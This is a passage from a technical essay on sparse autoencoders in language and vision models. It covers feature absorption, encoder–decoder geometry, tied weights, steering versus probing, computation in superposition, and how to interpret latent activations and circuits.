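| f varies in strength | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.26 |
| g sometimes occurs alone | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| g sometimes occurs alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

When f varies in strength, a single merged atom cannot reconstruct every combination of f and g. Judging from the numbers, the specific latent supplies about 0.78 of f, and the general latent adds whatever is missing. At a strength of 0.75 nothing is missing, so the general latent is inactive.

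In the last variation, g occurred without f 5% of the time, which weakened the absorption. Quadrupling the penalty fully restored it. The general latent then did not fire when both features were present, and the specific latent fired at 0.70 on g alone, adding about half a unit of f to the reconstruction even though f was absent. Training with the stronger penalty produced this error on rare inputs because it made the codes for common inputs sparser.

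Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on 12 perpendicular features, one of which occurred only with another, and saw the same pattern. The stated frequencies imply that 2.14 features were active on average, slightly more than the SAE could represent separately. Merging the pair reduced the average number of latents needed to 1.90. A larger k might therefore have prevented absorption in this test.

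### The word "short"

The clearest case in a language model comes from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, where one Gemma Scope latent detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but does not fire on "short". Another latent, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

This second latent's atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues set it to zero, the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" dropped far more than when they set any other latent to zero. Setting it to zero had no significant effect once they had removed the probe's direction from its atom, so the model was using the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent.

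They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The measured rates are probably too low, because the metric counts a case only when the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect. It misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

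### What the cosine can reveal

The two directions differ by varying amounts in trained SAEs:

| SAEs | Typical cosine between encoder and decoder |
|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma-2-9B, most layers | about 0.8 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma-2-9B, early layers | about 0.55 |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | well below the Gemma values |

The first row comes from *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and the others from Liu and Deng. Neel Nanda, who replicated Anthropic's early SAE work, found a median cosine of 0.5. Two random directions in several thousand dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.02 at most, so even the lower values show that a latent's encoder and decoder directions are closely related.

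In the SAE for text embeddings, latents whose atoms had a close neighbour tended to have lower encoder–decoder cosines, as the Σ⁻¹d formula predicts. With one neighbour and no noise, the predicted cosine is √(1 − c²), where c is the overlap between the two atoms. A cosine of 0.57 would require an overlap of 0.82 with a single neighbour, though several moderately similar neighbours could have the same effect.

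Absorption, however, produces cosines in the same range. In the toy model, both latents have a cosine of 0.71 between their encoder and decoder directions. Their encoder rows are also exactly those the formula gives for the atoms the SAE learned. The general latent's row, f − g, is perpendicular to the specific atom, f + g, and the specific latent's row, g, is perpendicular to the general atom, f. The encoder correctly avoids interference between the two atoms, but they overlap only because one of them is wrong. Comparing encoder and decoder directions therefore cannot show whether an overlap comes from the model or from the SAE.

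A high cosine doesn't rule out absorption either. *looking for feature absorption automatically*, another blog post, describes a solution in which the specific latent uses f + g as both its encoder row and its atom, with an offset of −1. Its score is 1 − 1 = 0 on f alone and 2 − 1 = 1 on f + g. This latent absorbs f even though the cosine between its encoder row and atom is 1, and only the general latent's encoder row and atom point in different directions. The post proposes looking for absorption in the latents' effects on later parts of the model instead.

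Avoiding interference can lower the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions towards zero but not below it. The best linear readout always has a positive dot product with its atom, because vᵢdᵢᵀΣ⁻¹dᵢ is positive for any invertible covariance matrix. A latent with a negative cosine adds a vector that would reduce its own score, which could be a sign of poor training.

Liu and Deng also compared the meanings of the two directions by projecting encoder rows onto the model's input tokens and decoder directions onto its output tokens. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder rows matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost no decoder directions matched a coherent group of output tokens. In the last layer, over half of the decoder directions matched one. A description based on only one direction would miss many of these latents.

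### Tied weights

In the toy models, absorption depends on each latent having separate encoder and decoder directions. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* therefore tests tied weights, as in the first step of ISTA, and finds that the SAE recovers every true feature.

Tying works here because it makes absorption hurt reconstruction. Suppose a tied SAE has the atoms f and (f + g)/√2. On the input f + g, their scores are 1 and 1.41, so both latents fire and the reconstruction is 2f + g instead of f + g. The general latent cannot subtract g from its score without also subtracting g from its atom, because the encoder and decoder share the same direction.

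This protection can fail even in two dimensions. The tied atoms (f − g)/√2 and (f + g)/√2 also reconstruct both kinds of input perfectly, and the first does not activate on f + g. Their L1 penalty is lower than that of the correct atoms if g is present on more than 41% of the inputs that contain f. In the toy model, g was present on 20% of those inputs, so the correct atoms had the lower penalty.

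Tying the encoder to the decoder also does less to prevent absorption when the encoder makes latents compete. For example, a tied TopK encoder with k = 1 and the atoms f and (f + g)/√2 selects only the merged atom when the input is f + g, and only f when the input is f. Absorption therefore gives perfect reconstruction again. Matching pursuit SAEs are also tied and can do the same, which may be why they did badly on the absorption test for Gemma-2-2B.

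The post also tests tied weights in superposition, with ten features in nine dimensions and overlaps of about 0.1 between features. The untied SAE showed absorption. The tied SAE recovered all ten directions, but its reconstruction error was no longer zero, as expected when each feature is read along its own atom. The post suggests reducing this error by penalizing differences between the encoder and decoder directions without forbidding them, or by training a tied SAE first and then fine-tuning its encoder separately.

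Commenters disagreed about whether this would work on language models. One agreed that untied weights are a "weird hack" but said that SAEs on real problems are much less sparse without them, and that the latents they produce are mostly interpretable and useful. The commenter also suggested that tied and untied encoders might both be the wrong inference procedure, and that the field might have to return to Bayesian methods. BeFOND later took roughly that approach.

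The post's author answered that extra sparsity is not a benefit if it comes from absorption, and that a model may represent some very frequently active features, such as "noun". Another commenter noted that Anthropic had untied the weights because this helped the encoder distinguish similar features. The author replied that absorption would produce the same evidence. The calculation above supports that reply, since the encoder rows would look the same in both cases, but it doesn't show which explanation accounts for most of the mismatch in real SAEs.

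There is little evidence on how much tying worsens SAEs trained on language models. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* trains tied TopK SAEs, but most of them also limit how many entries of each atom can be nonzero. On Pythia-70M, a tied SAE with 200 nonzero entries per atom out of 512 recovered 90.2% of the prediction loss, compared with 94.7% for an ordinary untied SAE. This difference of 4.5 percentage points reflects both restrictions, so tying alone probably reduces recovery by less.

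The tied SAEs also gained more from a better inference algorithm. On Llama-3.2-1B, orthogonal matching pursuit added 4 percentage points of recovered loss for a tied SAE with 102 entries per atom, but only 0.7 for an untied SAE with the same number of decoder weights. This comparison exaggerates the effect of tying. The untied SAE had only 816 latents in 2,048 dimensions, so they interfered with each other much less than the tied SAE's 16,384 latents did.

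Whitening the activations first could reduce the disadvantage of a tied encoder. It turns the covariance matrix Σ into the identity matrix, so the best linear readout of a feature is the feature's own atom in the whitened coordinates. A tied encoder is then as good as any other linear readout, although thresholds and sparsity can still favour encoder directions that differ from the decoder's. Whitening does not address absorption, which occurred in the toy models even when the true features were perpendicular.

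### Steering and probing

In theory, the decoder direction should be the better choice for steering, because steering adds a direction to the activations. In the two-atom example, adding d₁ raises only feature 1. The encoder direction (1, −0.75) equals 1.56d₁ − 0.94d₂, so adding it removes 0.6 units of feature 2 for every unit of feature 1 it adds. The same negative d₂ term makes the encoder direction better for detecting feature 1, because it cancels the effect of feature 2.

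Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the corresponding prediction for whole concepts instead of SAE latents. They compared texts with and without a concept and computed the difference Δμ between their mean activations. This difference plays the role of the decoder direction. They then varied λ in

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ_W is the covariance within each group of texts. A small λ gives a direction suited to detection, like an encoder row, and a very large λ gives Δμ itself. They compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

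Detection worked best at a smaller λ than steering did for both truthfulness and sentiment in instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The best probes ranked a text with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for Δμ. For truthfulness, those probes had 21–64% of Δμ's steering effect.

The sentiment result was less clear. The best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction had a 27–56% larger effect. But Sadeghi and Becker had used different kinds of text for probing and steering. When they matched the texts, the intermediate direction's advantage shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models, though the best directions for probing and steering still differed. A direct test on SAEs would compare steering with each latent's encoder row to steering with its atom, at equal side effects.

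A direction that detects a concept well may still steer the model away from it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that align with a concept but suppress it when added to the activations. This reversal cannot happen in the two-atom example, where adding the encoder direction always raises feature 1. In a language model, the effect of an added direction also depends on later layers, and a direction can be correlated with a concept without the model using it to express that concept.

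Decoder directions also vary in how well they steer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that mainly reflect the input from latents that mainly affect the output, and selects the second kind for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen combined a similar filter with labels from human-tagged forum posts. They then fixed the chosen latent's activation at a high value, which adds a multiple of its atom. SAEs had earlier done poorly on AxBench, a steering benchmark. This method came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark, but did not fully match prompting. Much of the earlier poor performance therefore came from how latents were chosen and labelled, not from steering with their atoms.

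## Whether features should be readable by a linear map

So far, a code has counted as better the closer it is to the features actually present in the activation vector. Explaining a language model's behaviour may require a different standard. If the model extracts features from its activations through single projections, it makes the same kinds of errors as a one-pass encoder. A code without those errors would then misdescribe how the model uses its activations, even though it describes the activations themselves correctly.

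### The argument for a weak encoder

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. They chose SAEs, which they call a weak algorithm, after trying several classical dictionary learning methods. They wanted to train on 8 billion activation vectors, which required a method that scales, and they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access.

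The worry arises because a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, w·x + b), the same formula as a ReLU latent. If no choice of w and b detects a feature reliably, then no single neuron that takes x as input can do so.

For example, the atoms in the dictionary of four atoms in three dimensions are the three axes and d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Suppose a neuron in the next layer reads along d₄ with a threshold of 0.9.

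| Input | Score along d₄ | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| d₄ | 1 | 0.1 |
| d₁ | 0.577 | 0 |
| d₁ + d₂ | 1.155 | 0.255 |

The neuron responds most strongly to d₁ + d₂, an input that does not contain its feature, d₄. A good optimizer correctly assigns d₄ a coefficient of zero on this input, but the neuron fires anyway, and so does everything that depends on it. An SAE that wrongly activates d₄ therefore describes this neuron's behavior better than the optimizer does.

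Bricken and colleagues also argue that the network cannot be doing exact compressed sensing because the problem is NP-hard. This part of their argument is weaker, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and the iterative methods they were worried about don't solve the NP-hard problem either. ISTA solves an easier convex problem, using only matrix multiplications and a threshold at each step, and a network can perform both operations.

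The comparison between an SAE and a layer also leaves out their sizes. The largest SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* had 131,072 latents for 512 neurons. Garg and colleagues observe that a layer has only as many linear probes as neurons, and suggest that layers must therefore do more than extract individual features. Although an SAE's simple encoder limits how it computes each latent, the SAE has far more latents than a layer has neurons, so it can find features that no neuron is devoted to.

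O'Neill and colleagues reply that a one-step encoder is "overly restrictive", because activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. They support this with the interpretability scores of their multilayer encoder on GPT-2 Small, but these scores do not measure what the model uses. Their argument also concerns the wrong layers. The layers before an activation vector determine what it contains, but the model can use a feature only through the layers after it. Only about three of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers come after the activations they studied, although three layers can still compute much more than one projection can.

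### Adding features and reading them

People often use "linear representation hypothesis" for two different claims. Linear representation means that features add up, as in x = Dh. Linear accessibility means that a linear map recovers the coefficients, so every feature i has a direction bᵢ for which bᵢ·x is within a small error ε of hᵢ.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues complain that people routinely confuse the two. Garg and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's early work on superposition, which says that linear representation lets a neuron in the next layer select a feature in one step.

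A linear map can recover the features h from x = Dh when there are as many dimensions as features and the atoms are linearly independent, because D is then invertible. Klindt and colleagues describe a theorem that explains why classifiers might represent the variables behind their data linearly, but the theorem assumes this case. Under superposition, features that are represented linearly may not be linearly readable, because reading every sparse code with a linear map takes many more dimensions than representing it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature and nonlinear if it cannot.

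Accessibility does not require the atoms to be nearly perpendicular to each other. What matters is the overlap between each reading direction and the other features' atoms. Garg and colleagues prove this with a construction that starts from nearly perpendicular directions cᵢ and two further directions, p and q, which are nearly perpendicular to all the others and to each other:

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp (atom), bᵢ = cᵢ + λq (reading direction).

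With λ = 3, any two atoms have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's atom and reading direction have a cosine of only about 0.1. Yet a linear map reads every feature well, because bᵢ·aᵢ is about 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ is about 0. The shared component p makes the atoms similar, but the reading directions are nearly orthogonal to it. Strongly overlapping atoms therefore don't prove that the model needs a nonlinear method to read the features.

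Linear representation also limits what even the strongest optimizer can recover. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a picture with a blue triangle and a red square. If the activation were just the sum of the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", it would be the same for a blue square and a red triangle. No decoder could recover which colour belongs to which shape from that sum, so a model that distinguishes the two pictures must represent more than these four features.

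### Readable but not usable

A linear map may separate inputs with a feature from those without it, yet produce a result the model can't do much with. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish between features that are only separable and features whose score stays within ε of 0 or 1.

Suppose the model must detect whether two features are both present. A neuron can add their scores and apply a threshold. If each score is within ε of its correct value (1 if the feature is present, 0 if it is absent), the sum is at least 2 − 2ε when both features are present and at most 1 + 2ε otherwise, so a threshold can separate the two cases whenever ε is below ¼.

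Now suppose that each score can be from 0 to 0.49 when its feature is absent and from 0.51 to 1 when it is present. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 detects either feature perfectly. But the sum can be as low as 1.02 when both are present and as high as 1.49 when only one is, so the neuron can't reliably tell these cases apart. The layer could first use steeper neurons to widen the gap in each score from 0.02 to 1, but this would multiply any noise by 50. Hänni and colleagues prove that when the gap can be arbitrarily small, there may be no MLP layer after which the combination is separable.

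A perfect probe therefore does not show that the model can compute with a feature, let alone that it does. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of its sparse input features linearly readable. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, a probe can average the outputs of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, then subtract the average output of those whose weights have opposite signs. The two averages are equal when only one feature is active, but about 0.80 and 0.33 when both are active and the weights are standard normal. The difference thus signals that both features are present, although nobody trained the network to compute this and nothing later in the network needs it.

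A one-pass encoder can therefore find combinations that the model never uses, which undercuts part of the case for weak encoders, namely that they find only what the model can reach. Hänni and colleagues themselves advise caution about how many SAE features a model actively uses in its computation.

### How much a layer can compute

Theories of computation in superposition concern how many features a layer can compute with, as opposed to store. Hänni and colleagues again use the AND of pairs of features. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires only if at least two of them are active. To check whether features 1 and 2 are both present, the next step averages all the neurons that read both. All of these neurons fire if both features are present, but otherwise the only ones that fire are the few that happen to read at least two active features.

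One layer's errors pass into the next layer, so they can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert error-correction layers, which greatly reduce the interference in slightly noisy features. A network of width d can then run deep computations on about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 260,000 features for d = 4,096. These layers act partly like an iterative algorithm, but they start from features that a linear map can already read with little error, so they are not evidence that a model can recover features that linear maps cannot.

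Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to prove an upper limit on the number of features a layer can compute. If a network must be able to compute any chosen list of M pairwise ANDs, its weights must specify that list, which takes on the order of M·log M bits. A layer with n inputs and n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, M can be at most on the order of n²/log n. With the unknown constant set to one, the limit for a layer of width 4,096 is one or two million features. The layer's activation vector could represent a number of features that grows exponentially with n.

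Adler and Shavit also construct networks with a fixed number of layers that come close to this limit without errors, but the construction is for inputs with a small, fixed number of active features. For v active features, it needs an additional factor of about v·2^v·log m, and v·2^v alone exceeds 10,000 when v is 10.

The limit supports the worry that activations can contain far more features than the model computes with. It applies no matter how the layer reads its inputs, so it does not favour one-pass encoders over iterative ones. A large enough dictionary will contain unused features with either kind of encoder.

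On typical inputs, one projection per neuron can be enough for useful computation. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, consider m features with random atoms, k of them active with strength 1, and a single layer that has to compute the AND of every pair. With the best common threshold, all outputs are correct with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds about

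k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))².

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the formula allows about 24 features to be active at once. Allowing 100 would require about 20,600 dimensions. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only in the limit of large k and m. The calculation also assumes a separate neuron for each pair of features, and a million features have about 500 billion pairs. It therefore shows that any of these readings can be made from the vector, but not that a real layer could make them all.

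Li and colleagues found that making the expected number of errors vanish can take up to twice as many dimensions as getting every output right on nearly all inputs. The errors come in bursts because one badly misread feature can cause errors in every pair it belongs to. A model that tolerates these rare failures can therefore use a narrower layer.

Some evidence suggests that real models tolerate small errors. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 Small in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output, which they consider weak evidence for error correction. The results could also mean that small differences in coefficients have little effect on the model's output. If so, an optimizer that computes a weak feature's coefficient exactly might add precision that makes no difference to the model.

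### Explaining away across layers

The strongest objection to the argument for weak encoders is that a layer is more than its individual neurons. An MLP layer adds to the model's activations the vector

V·max(0, Wx + b),

so each direction it writes gets a weighted sum of many neurons' outputs. An encoder with a hidden layer computes its scores in the same way. Judged by what one whole layer can extract, the matching encoder therefore has a hidden layer.

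The preceding layer can correct the neuron's error in the four-atom example. Suppose that layer has one neuron per axis, which computes max(0, xᵢ − 0.577), and that it subtracts 0.577 times each output along d₄. On d₁ + d₂, the score along d₄ falls from 1.155 to 0.667, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.9 does not fire. On d₄ alone, the correction is zero and the score stays at 1. With this form of explaining away, an optimizer's code describes the neuron correctly, but an encoder that projects the earlier activation onto d₄ does not.

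Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoding similar to LISTA. Vompa infers that language models, which are usually transformers, could use features that standard SAEs cannot reach, but says the extent to which they do so is unknown. The proof does not show that training produces the weights needed for such decoding.

Size also limits how much explaining away a layer can do. A language model's MLP layers commonly have about four neurons per dimension, or 16,384 neurons for 4,096 dimensions. A full ISTA step on a million features would need a threshold for each feature, but a layer of this size has one neuron for every 61 features. It could share neurons between features, as in the constructions of Hänni and colleagues, or correct only the confusions that matter most for prediction. Most plausibly, the model explains away some interference over several layers and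 makes mistakes about the rest, in which case neither a one-pass encoder nor a converged optimizer would match it exactly.

### What interventions can tell

Interventions can test which code better matches what the model uses. Bricken and colleagues note that SAE training does not use a feature's effects on the model's output, so those effects provide an independent check. They are also an independent check on a code that an optimizer computes, since the optimizer uses only reconstruction error and sparsity.

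The simplest intervention replaces the whole activation vector with its reconstruction. Google DeepMind's pursuit codes did better than encoders on this test. Vompa ran a similar test on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B and layer 5 of the vision model CLIP, with 32 active latents. The test compared a TopK SAE, a matching pursuit SAE and a new design called IHT-SAE. IHT-SAE starts from a TopK code, uses the residual to correct all the scores, and selects the largest again. The table shows the average rise in the model's loss over three training runs.

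| SAE | CLIP, explained variance | CLIP, added loss | Qwen, explained variance | Qwen, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.999 | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.999 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 picks | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.999 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, every iterative encoder cut the added loss by roughly half or more. On Qwen, matching pursuit cut it by more than half, but 16 rounds of IHT, which take about as much computation, increased it. Explained variance hardly differed on Qwen, probably because a few huge activations make up most of the variance. Vompa suggests that matching pursuit does well on Qwen because it removes these outliers first.

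These results show that some iterative codes preserve more of the information the model uses. They can't show that the model computes with the individual latents, because a better reconstruction tends to disrupt the model less, whatever its latents represent. Each SAE also learned its own dictionary, so better dictionary atoms may explain the difference.

Tests that edit individual latents come closer to answering this question. RAVEL is one such test, and BeFOND scores high on it, but BeFOND too has its own dictionary. On Pythia-160M, Sun and colleagues' optimized codes, which used each SAE's own decoder, generally did better on such tests than the encoder's codes, but results from one small model are only weak evidence.

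A more decisive test would use one dictionary and inputs on which the two codes disagree. For a given latent, an experimenter could first subtract a fixed amount of its atom on inputs where both codes indicate that the feature is present, and on inputs where both indicate that it is absent. If the model applies a threshold to the feature, the subtraction should change the output in the first group and have little effect in the second. The experimenter would then make the same subtraction on inputs where the codes disagree and see which group the effect resembles.

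In the four-atom example, the two codes give d₄ different coefficients on the input d₁ + d₂. Without the correction from the previous layer, subtracting 0.1·d₄ lowers the neuron's output by 0.1, just as it does on d₄ alone, so the encoder's code describes the neuron's behavior better. With the correction, the neuron outputs zero both before and after the subtraction, and the optimizer's code is the better description.

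The subtraction has to be the same size for every activation, and large enough to move each one off any plateau around it. The test also fails if the model responds linearly to the atom, because the output then changes by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The test should include unusual combinations of features, because a trained encoder and an optimizer are most likely to disagree on those.

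### What the model uses and what the activation contains

Which sparse code is right also depends on what it is for. Suppose a model is given a story about Christmas in July, set in Spain, and adds snow because its "Christmas" and "December" features overlap. An encoder that wrongly marks "December" as active would help someone find the cause of the mistake, while an optimizer that correctly leaves it out would not.

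Someone who uses the activations to find out when the story takes place wants the optimizer's answer, regardless of the model's errors. The same is true for anyone who needs to know what an activation vector reveals. If a company stores activations from private conversations, the risk to its users depends on what the best available decoder can recover, even if the model never uses those details.

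Predicting the effect of an edit, or explaining why the model gave an answer, requires knowing which features the model uses. A weak encoder gives a reasonable first guess, since single neurons have the same limits. But it can detect features that the model doesn't use and miss ones that a whole layer can extract. A claim that the model used a feature therefore needs support from an intervention, whichever method produced the code.

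## How to read a latent when its encoder is imperfect

A latent's activation on a piece of text is a single number, usually zero. It combines the feature's own coefficient with interference and noise, so the same value can be strong evidence about the feature in one case and almost none in another.

### Weak and strong activations

A weak activation is much less likely to mean that a feature is present when the feature is rare. In the earlier example of a 4,096-dimensional layer with random atoms and 100 features active at strength 1, the interference on each latent has a standard deviation of about 0.16. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a feature is present, given its latent's score.

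| Score | Feature present on 1 input in 10 | Feature present on 1 input in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 27% |
| 0.8 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The rare feature is absent so often that interference produces more activations of its latent than the feature does, up to a score of about 0.72. These percentages would not hold exactly in a real model, where features vary in strength and a score of 0.6 could come from a feature that is present but weak. Still, weak activations are most suspect when the latent seldom fires. Google DeepMind's encoder and pursuit codes for one latent also differed mainly on weak activations.

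A strong activation is better evidence, but it can also come from several related features adding up. For example, in the dictionary of three axes and d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, the input d₁ + d₂ activates d₄ strongly even though d₄ is absent.

In tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, denser SAEs (those with a higher L0) had higher recall but lower precision. So as L0 rises, a zero becomes better evidence that the feature is absent, but an activation becomes weaker evidence that it is present.

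### What a zero can mean

For a rare feature, almost every zero is correct because the feature is almost always absent. A zero is doubtful when something else about the input suggests the feature is present, as when a latent for animals doesn't activate on a sentence about a dog.

In that case, absorption is one possible explanation, since a latent for dogs may already cover "animal". The feature may also be present but too weak to activate the latent. In the layer described above, a threshold of 0.7 misses a feature of strength 1 about 3% of the time, but a feature of strength 0.6 about 74% of the time. With TopK, a latent can have a fairly high score and still be set to zero because k others score higher. Some features have no latent, so the latent with the closest label is not a detector for them.

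Latents that cannot be negative add another ambiguity. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an axis from "pressure too low" to "pressure too high", which an ordinary SAE has to split between two latents. A zero on the "too high" latent could mean low pressure, normal pressure or no mention of pressure. The paper's SAE lets one latent take both signs, but a negative value is not always easier to interpret. In a blinded audit, the two sides of a latent rarely had meanings that could be named as opposites.

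### How far to trust a magnitude

An L1 penalty lowers activations, while interference can move them either way. Gated SAEs avoid the penalty's shrinkage by computing whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an ablation in which removing shrinkage alone accounted for only a small part of Gated SAEs' better reconstruction, and most of the gain came with better learned directions.

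The encoder's errors vary from input to input, so multiplying a latent's activations by a constant would not correct them. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained a ReLU SAE on synthetic data with 3,072 features in 768 dimensions. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but its codes had an MCC of only 0.833. Recomputing the codes with FISTA on the same dictionary raised the MCC to 0.975. MCC averages correlations, which do not change when every activation of a latent grows by the same factor, so the encoder's errors must have involved more than a constant rescaling of each latent.

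Latent magnitudes can also vary surprisingly widely without making reconstruction worse, which matters to anyone who edits latents. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences whose next word should be "is" or "are", depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They transferred the values of a few chosen latents from one sentence to the other and checked whether the model now preferred the other verb. They then repeated the edit with a second code that used only latents the encoder had activated and reconstructed the activations at least as well. The second edit had the same length as the first at every word position. On Gemma-2-9B, the result of the check still differed between the two codes on 77 of 478 inputs.

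Zhang and colleagues built the second code to make its edit point away from the encoder's, so the result shows how much freedom reconstruction allows, not how large the differences usually are. An ordinary least-squares refit stayed much closer to the encoder's code. With the total length of the edits matched, it changed the verdict on only 12 of 304 inputs for Llama-3.1-8B. When they scaled each edit to shift the model's output probabilities as much as the encoder's edit did, the disagreements fell from 77 to 8 for the second code and from 12 to zero for the refit, so most of them came from differences in how strongly the edits acted. But this scaling uses the outputs being compared, so it can help diagnose a disagreement but cannot show which code is right.

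### One latent, two labels

Automatic labels usually come from the inputs that activate a latent most strongly, so they describe the encoder row. Steering effects describe the atom, as do lists of the output words that the latent makes more likely. One label may not fit both. For example, the Gemma latent that fires on "short" also adds part of the "starts with S" direction, so the label "short" fits its encoder row but describes only part of its atom.

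Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the atoms are wrong but the encoder compensates by spreading information over correlated atoms. Such a latent could detect a concept well but work poorly for steering towards it. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose ranking latents using gradients from the model's output, based on the hypothesis that active latents contribute unequally to the output and only the influential ones are useful for steering.

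It is safer to describe the encoder row and the atom separately and test each description. To test the encoder row's description, a person or a language model can use it to predict which new texts activate the latent. The test set should include texts that activate the latent weakly and texts that have the described property but don't activate it, because the top examples reveal neither kind of error. To test the atom's description, one can add the atom to the model's activations on unrelated text and check whether the output changes as described.

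### Circuits made of latents

Circuit analysis traces which parts of a model produce an answer, often using SAE latents as the parts. A common method compares a clean input with a corrupted one and scores each latent by roughly the change in its activation times the output's sensitivity to the latent's atom.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies SAEs with a total of 425,984 latents to all 26 layers of a Gemma model. Only latents whose activation differs between the two inputs get credit, about 10,700 to 31,100 per example. Whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct goes into an error term. The experiment computes this term on the clean input and holds it fixed so adding the SAEs does not change the model's output.

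An encoder error can move credit to the wrong latent. In the four-atom dictionary, suppose the clean input is 2d₁ + d₂, the corrupted input is 2d₁, and a later layer reads along d₂. Only feature 2 changes, so with the correct codes its latent would get all the credit. But a tied TopK encoder with k = 2 selects d₁ and d₄ on both inputs, so the latent for feature 2 is zero both times and gets no credit. The latent for feature 4 gets a third of the credit because it is 0.577 higher on the clean input, even though feature 4 is absent from both inputs. The error term gets the other two thirds.

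The error term can also contain much of the information a probe uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests a linear probe for deception at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. Removing the SAE latents most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the SAE's reconstruction, but almost none on the raw activations. If both tests subtract the same vectors, the probe's score changes by the same amount in each. The raw activations must then start further from the decision boundary, probably because the error term carries much of the probe's signal. A circuit made only of latents would omit that part of the signal.

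### Errors that perfect inference would keep

Some faults in a code come from the sparse coding objective, so a better encoder would not remove them. Mencattini and colleagues argue this for vision models, which divide an image into a grid of patches and compute an activation vector for each. SAE latents on these models often have holes, so a latent for grass might fire on most of a lawn but not on a few patches in the middle.

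Mencattini and colleagues treat sparse coding as probabilistic inference, adapting an argument from work by Lubana and colleagues on successive words in language models. If the noise is Gaussian, minimizing reconstruction error plus a penalty λR(Z) gives the most probable codes under a prior proportional to exp(−λR(Z)), where Z contains the codes of all the patches. The usual penalty is a sum with one term per patch. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior treats the patches as independent. Shuffling the patches together with their codes therefore leaves the objective unchanged. This derivation doesn't involve the encoder, so an exact optimizer would make the same assumption.

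They point to a second fault with the same origin. At a fixed sparsity, the dictionary that reconstructs best can have atoms that mix several concepts.

The independence assumption does not create holes by itself. If every patch of the lawn clearly contains the "grass" feature, an exact optimizer will find it in every patch. But if the evidence in one patch is weak, the objective has no term that would fill the hole. Running an optimizer on the same dictionary and counting how many holes disappear would show how many come from the encoder.

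Mencattini and colleagues propose Spatial-SAE, which splits each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part. The encoder predicts the smooth part from the neighbouring patches and computes the local part from what is left. Extra loss terms push neighbouring patches towards similar smooth parts and different local parts. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE beat an ordinary SAE on synthetic images, in 300 matched runs for each way of enforcing sparsity.

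| Sparsity method | Better MCC | Better F1 | Better reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |

They also tested it on DINOv2, a vision model, using photographs in which people had labelled every object. For each type of object, they took the best latent's F1 as a percentage of a linear probe's F1. With TopK, the average rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. A score for how well the codes match the boundaries of labelled regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9. But the ordinary SAE explained more of the variance, by 0.11 for coarse spatial patterns and 0.37 for the finest ones.

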